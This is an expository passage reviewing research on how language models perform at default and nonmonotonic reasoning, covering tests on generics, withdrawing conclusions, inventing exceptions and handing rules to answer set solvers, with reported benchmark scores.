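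In the early 1990s Renée Elio and Francis Jeffry Pelletier gave problems of this kind to people, who often departed from the expected answers. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) summarises one finding, that people often resist applying a default to an individual that they know breaks another default. Suppose dogs are hairy, dogs have four legs, and Fido is a dog with three legs. The expected answer is that Fido is hairy, because the two defaults are unrelated. People who hesitate are not obviously wrong, since one broken rule can be a sign that others are broken too. McCarthy had a similar worry about the man with a wife in Vancouver and an employer in Toronto. Pelletier and Elio later argued that human practice should set the standard for default reasoning.

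The logics also differ in what follows from the same premises. Suppose adults normally have driving licences and Mary doesn't have one. Reiter's default can only be used to infer that an adult has a licence, so nothing follows in his logic about Mary's age. In rational closure, it follows that she is not an adult, because otherwise she would be an exception to the default. Kirkpatrick and Sterken count this inference among the uncontroversial ones.

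A model that gets such a question wrong may therefore have reasoned badly, or it may have given the answer that many people would give or that follows in another logic. Researchers have mostly judged models against expert opinion or a formal definition, and have seldom asked people the same questions.

### Reading "birds fly"

In linguistics, generics are sentences like "birds fly" that state a generalisation without specifying how many cases it covers. In 2024 Alina Leidinger and her colleagues reported that seven language models handled generics and exceptions partly as people do, but that the models' answers were unstable. A model's answer about whether birds fly might change if the prompt also included the fact that owls fly, or even that lions have manes.

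Kirkpatrick and Sterken ran a broader test on 28 models from 2023 and 2024, using 20 patterns of reasoning with generics. They prepared 20 examples of each pattern, plus versions with invented words such as "zarpies" so that models could not rely on facts about real animals. The models had to answer only "yes" or "no".

One pattern adds an irrelevant fact to Lifschitz's problem about the blocks. Hummingbirds drink nectar, Henry and Frank are hummingbirds, Frank doesn't drink nectar, and Henry is quick. Can we defeasibly infer that Henry drinks nectar? The answer is yes, because the default applies to both birds, the facts block it only for Frank, and Henry's speed is irrelevant. Gemini 1.5 Flash, when told to reason step by step, answered no. It wrote that Henry probably drinks nectar, but it treated Frank as evidence against the rule and noted that the inference could turn out to be false,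 which is true of any defeasible inference.

Another pattern uses Nixon's two defaults, that Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not. We can infer that Quakers who are not Republicans are pacifists, because only the first default applies to them. The inference fails for Quakers who are Republicans, because both defaults apply and neither has priority. In a version of the second case where snerfs are happy and quandles are not, GPT-4 answered correctly but explained that "Snerfs are happy" means all snerfs are happy. If neither rule had exceptions, no snerf could be a quandle, so GPT-4 reached the right answer from the wrong interpretation.

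On the 15 patterns that Kirkpatrick and Sterken considered uncontroversial, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0% and GPT-4 93.5%. Kirkpatrick and Sterken give 50% as the score for guessing, which makes weaker models look better than they are. The right answer is "yes" for 12 of the 15 patterns, so a model that always said yes would score about 80%, which is what Phi-2 and Llama 2 13B scored. Seven models scored above 90%, which is harder to explain by a tendency to say yes.

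The models' scores depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question. Among the models that had scored above 75%, telling them to explain their reasoning before answering lowered the score by 11 points on average. GPT-4 lost 13 points and Claude 3 Sonnet 16, although one version of GPT-4o gained 17. Showing a few solved examples first helped several weak models, but Claude 3 Opus lost 7 points. In the problem about the exceptional individual, replacing "infer" with "conclude" hardly affected which models did well. But when the researchers put all the premises into one long "if" clause and asked whether the conclusion was reasonable, the models' scores were unrelated to their scores on the original wording.

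Kirkpatrick and Sterken also tested whether models distinguish "birds fly" from "all birds fly". Only the second, together with "Tweety is a bird", deductively implies that Tweety flies. The table gives the average percentage of "yes" answers across the 28 models for four patterns, with the correct answer in each heading:

| Premises | Generic, defeasible inference (yes) | Generic, deductive inference (no) | "All", deductive inference (yes) |
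|---|---|---|---|
| A default and a case of it | 81% | 75% | 75% |
| The same, plus an irrelevant fact | 76% | 69% | 68% |
| The same, plus an irrelevant default | 73% | 70% | 65% |
| A default and a case that lacks the property | 80% | 66% | 69% |

Adding "all" made almost no difference. (In the other four patterns Kirkpatrick and Sterken compared, the premises mention an actual or possible exception, which conflicts with "all" and makes the answers hard to interpret.) The models may have read the generic as a universal rule, ignored the word "deductively", or tended to say yes. The averages include some very weak models, so they don't show that Claude 3 Opus had this problem. Kirkpatrick and Sterken left newer models such as o3 and GPT-5 for future work.

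In 2025, Emily Allaway and Kathleen McKeown published DEFREASING, a set of about 95,000 questions covering five patterns in which one kind of thing inherits properties from another, and tested 12 models on it. A model has to recognise whether new information makes an inference stronger or weaker, even if the conclusion stays the same. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer open models on the questions, including the small Qwen3.5-4B, which got 70% right. Across a dozen model settings, those that did better on *ArgGYM*'s own test of formal argument did slightly worse on DEFREASING. This is weak evidence that following formal rules and understanding generics in English are somewhat separate skills.

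### Withdrawing too little and too much

These tests mostly present all the facts at once. In a conversation, the exception often arrives after the model has answered. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (*DERELAB*, 2026) wrote a program that generates such conversations from Lifschitz's two main types, default reasoning and inheritance. Each conversation starts with a hypothesis and rules about nonsense words, then reveals one new fact at a time. After each fact, the model says whether the hypothesis holds, doesn't hold or is unknown. In the conversations about defaults, it also says whether the fact strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or made no difference. The program computes the right answers. The main test has 900 conversations with 18,390 questions.

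Sadhu and colleagues looked at cases where a model had just answered yes. They compared its accuracy when the next fact supported the hypothesis with its accuracy when the next fact defeated it. The table shows how many percentage points lower the accuracy was for defeating facts, for some of the nine models:

| | Defaults | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
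| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 | 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 | 25 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 1 | 7 |

GPT-5.1 answered correctly only 3.5% of the time when given a fact that defeated a default conclusion. GPT-5-mini described 95% of such facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right answer about the conclusion only 20% of the time. So at least for GPT-5-mini, the difficulty was usually in withdrawing the conclusion rather than in recognising the evidence against it.

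Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, after the human tendency to discount unwelcome evidence, but they did not test people or investigate the cause. The model may simply be repeating its earlier "yes", which is still in the conversation. GPT-5-mini had no such difficulty with inheritance, where it also had to withdraw conclusions, so it can do this in at least some cases. The order of the questions also affected the results. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy at recognising facts that weaken the hypothesis fell from 97% to 26% when the researchers asked about a fact's effect before asking about the hypothesis.

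Extended reasoning almost eliminated the problem in Qwen3-32B, the opposite of what Kirkpatrick and Sterken found when they told older models to reason step by step. One likely reason is that developers trained Qwen3 to reason at length, whereas most of the older models were only instructed to. GPT-5.1 ran without extended reasoning, so its result is a poor guide to how current reasoning models would do.

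Models can also give up a conclusion too quickly. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. In one example, A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. Every model correctly chooses B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority, but B is still the right choice because it has the highest score.

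In cases like this, where the answer should stay the same, the models were right only 46.7% of the time, compared with 93.1% when the answer should change. They often dropped the answer when a reason for it was withdrawn. Doyle's truth maintenance system avoids this error by keeping a belief as long as any sufficient support for it remains. Asking for a brief explanation before the answer raised accuracy in these cases to 74.5%. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by about nine points on this task, but only three on average across four tasks. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether the leading commercial models make the same mistake.

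Every logic gives the same answer about who should win after B loses priority, so these errors cannot come from the standard used to judge the models. Both studies included Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that the tasks explain the opposite results better than the choice of models does. A model given a new fact that counts against a conclusion isn't told to change its answer, whereas the instruction to withdraw a statement seems to suggest that something should change. In both cases the model often fails to work out the answer again from the facts that now hold.

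Belief-R, a test from 2024, makes the exception less obvious. It draws on psychological experiments in which people read, for example, that if a student has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to write. Most people conclude that she will study late, but many withdraw that conclusion when they also read that if the library stays open, she will study late. The added sentence suggests that the library might be closed, without saying so. In Deveci and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-4B almost never withdrew an earlier conclusion on Belief-R when it should have. It scored 49.9% on a measure that gives equal weight to keeping and revising conclusions, about what it would get by never revising them.

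### When all the rules are explicit

The same small model, Qwen3.5-4B, does well when it is given every rule and exception. LogicNMR, a 2022 benchmark by Xiu and colleagues, gives a model explicit defaults and then updates the facts. It was difficult for models at the time, but Qwen3.5-4B scored 94%. The model also scored 93% on BoardgameQA, where sources contradict each other and the model is told which source to prefer.

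Deveci and colleagues made the rules explicit and the problems much harder. ArgGYM builds arguments from defaults, in the tradition of Dung's argumentation. An argument can attack another's premises, conclusion, or use of a default. A model may have to work out which claims still hold, find out why a claim fails, or add something that restores it. For example, tying wings on a penguin restores the conclusion that it flies. A program checks the answers by computing their consequences. ArgGYM has 1,440 problems of 12 types, and an answer counts only if all of it is right.

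The best of 18 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% of the problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.9%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 45.0%, and the best Qwen model 39.3%. Scores were often much higher with partial credit. On problems that asked for the status of several claims, DeepSeek earned about 90% of the available marks but got every claim right in only 34% of the problems. The test did not include Claude or OpenAI's commercial models.

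Some of the difficulty has little to do with common sense. When two arguments conflict, ArgGYM uses one of two rules to decide which is stronger. One rule compares the last defaults that the arguments use, and the other compares their weakest steps. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 93% of the problems that used the first rule and 72% of those that used the second. Most people have never heard of either rule, so these scores measure how accurately a model applies an unfamiliar definition.

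Deveci and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B on newly generated problems, rewarding it for correct answers. Its score on problems it had not seen rose from 20% to 53%. It improved mostly on problems that required changing a set of rules to get a given result, and much less on those that required working out what a set of rules implied. The training made no difference on DEFREASING or Belief-R.

### Inventing the exception

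Sometimes a reasoner knows that a default has failed and has to decide how far the exception goes. If a theory predicts that all the birds in an aviary fly, and somebody observes a penguin that doesn't, the useful exception covers all penguins. An exception for only that penguin would leave the same mistake in place for the next one, while an exception for all birds would discard correct predictions about sparrows.

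*DeFAb* (June 2026) turned this kind of problem into a test. A model has to propose a change that explains an observation by overriding a default, without disturbing unrelated predictions. A rule-based solver answered every question correctly in less than 50 microseconds. The best of four leading models scored 65%, but 23.5% when scored on the worst of four ways of writing the problem. Much of the failure therefore came from sensitivity to how the problem was written. The solver's perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because it received the problems in exactly the form it needed.

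The researchers then rebuilt the test with new tasks from a database of gene functions. In October, Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez (2026), in *DeFAb*, reported results for six models on 336 tasks, each written in two styles. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol solved every task in both styles. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved all 336 in one style but only 133 in the other, and all 203 of its failures were answers that did not meet the format requirements. Across the six models there were 1,054 failures:

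- 652 answers broke the format requirements.
- 366 answers reached the length limit.
- 36 answers were in the right form but did not solve the problem.

The new results do not refute the June ones, because the tasks are different and probably easier. Only 36 of the 336 tasks ask for an exception, while the rest ask for a missing fact or rule. Cooper and colleagues also found that an answer can pass by exempting only the observed case, such as one penguin. Still, before treating a low score on such a test as a failure of reasoning, readers should check how many answers were merely in the wrong format.

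The test in *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) comes closer to measuring whether a model finds the right scope. It uses McCarthy's predicate for abnormality. The test gives a model several small worlds, each with about ten objects, and a default that some of the objects break. For example, the default might be that anything that stands in a certain relation to an object with property P should have property Q, unless it is abnormal. The model has to write a single formula that defines "abnormal" for all the worlds. A program checks whether the default holds under that definition. It also counts the exceptions, because a formula that made everything abnormal would always pass the first check.

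Batzoglou tested 11 models on 600 problems, then tried their formulas on new worlds of the same kind. Claude Opus 4.6's formulas worked on the original worlds in 99% of the problems, with about one more exception per world than the theoretical minimum, but they worked on the new worlds in only 62%. Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 95% to 82%, and GPT-5.4 from 85% to 25%. GPT-5.4 came closest to the minimum on the original worlds, but its formulas were more than four times as long as Opus's, apparently because it described the particular objects that broke the default instead of finding what they had in common.

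A few worlds are rarely enough to determine which exception is correct, so even an ideal reasoner would sometimes fail on new worlds. Batzoglou did not give the problems to people or to programs designed to learn logical rules, so it is unclear how much better anyone could do. But some models generalised much better than others that had seen the same worlds.

### Letting a solver do the reasoning

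One reply to all these failures is that a language model can leave the consequences of defaults to an answer set solver. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, tested this with five models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. Their method has four steps:

1. The model translates the problem into rules.
2. The solver clingo runs the program and returns its answer sets or an error message.
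3. The model either accepts the result or rewrites the program.
4. The cycle repeats until the model accepts a result or reaches the limit on revisions.

The model gets a short guide to the programming language, but no examples of the task and no hand-written knowledge.

This helped a great deal on MultiLogicNMR, a successor to LogicNMR in which a theory can have several answer sets. Average accuracy rose from 59.0% to 90.5% on questions about whether a conclusion holds in all of the answer sets, and from 52.9% to 81.0% on questions about whether it holds in at least one. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 88.5% to 100% on the first kind of question and from 61% to 94% on the second. Both kinds concern cases like Nixon's, and answering them requires a systematic search through the possibilities, which solvers do well.

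On BoardgameQA the average fell from 84.7% to 82.4%, although the four models trained to reason at length gained about four points. Ishay and Lee suggest that a model can handle this test without a solver because the text states which rule has priority. They also suggest that some of the questions may have been in the training data. The models they used were no longer the strongest by the time the paper appeared. A solver would have fewer errors to correct in a stronger model that makes few mistakes with explicit rules.

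The solver also depends on a correct translation into rules. In Ishay and Lee's method, the same model that wrote the rules checks whether the result looks right, so it can accept a wrong answer that seems plausible. A solver makes sense for a shop that already has a written refund policy with a list of exceptions. It helps less with the student in the library, because the model has to supply the rule about closed libraries that the program needs.
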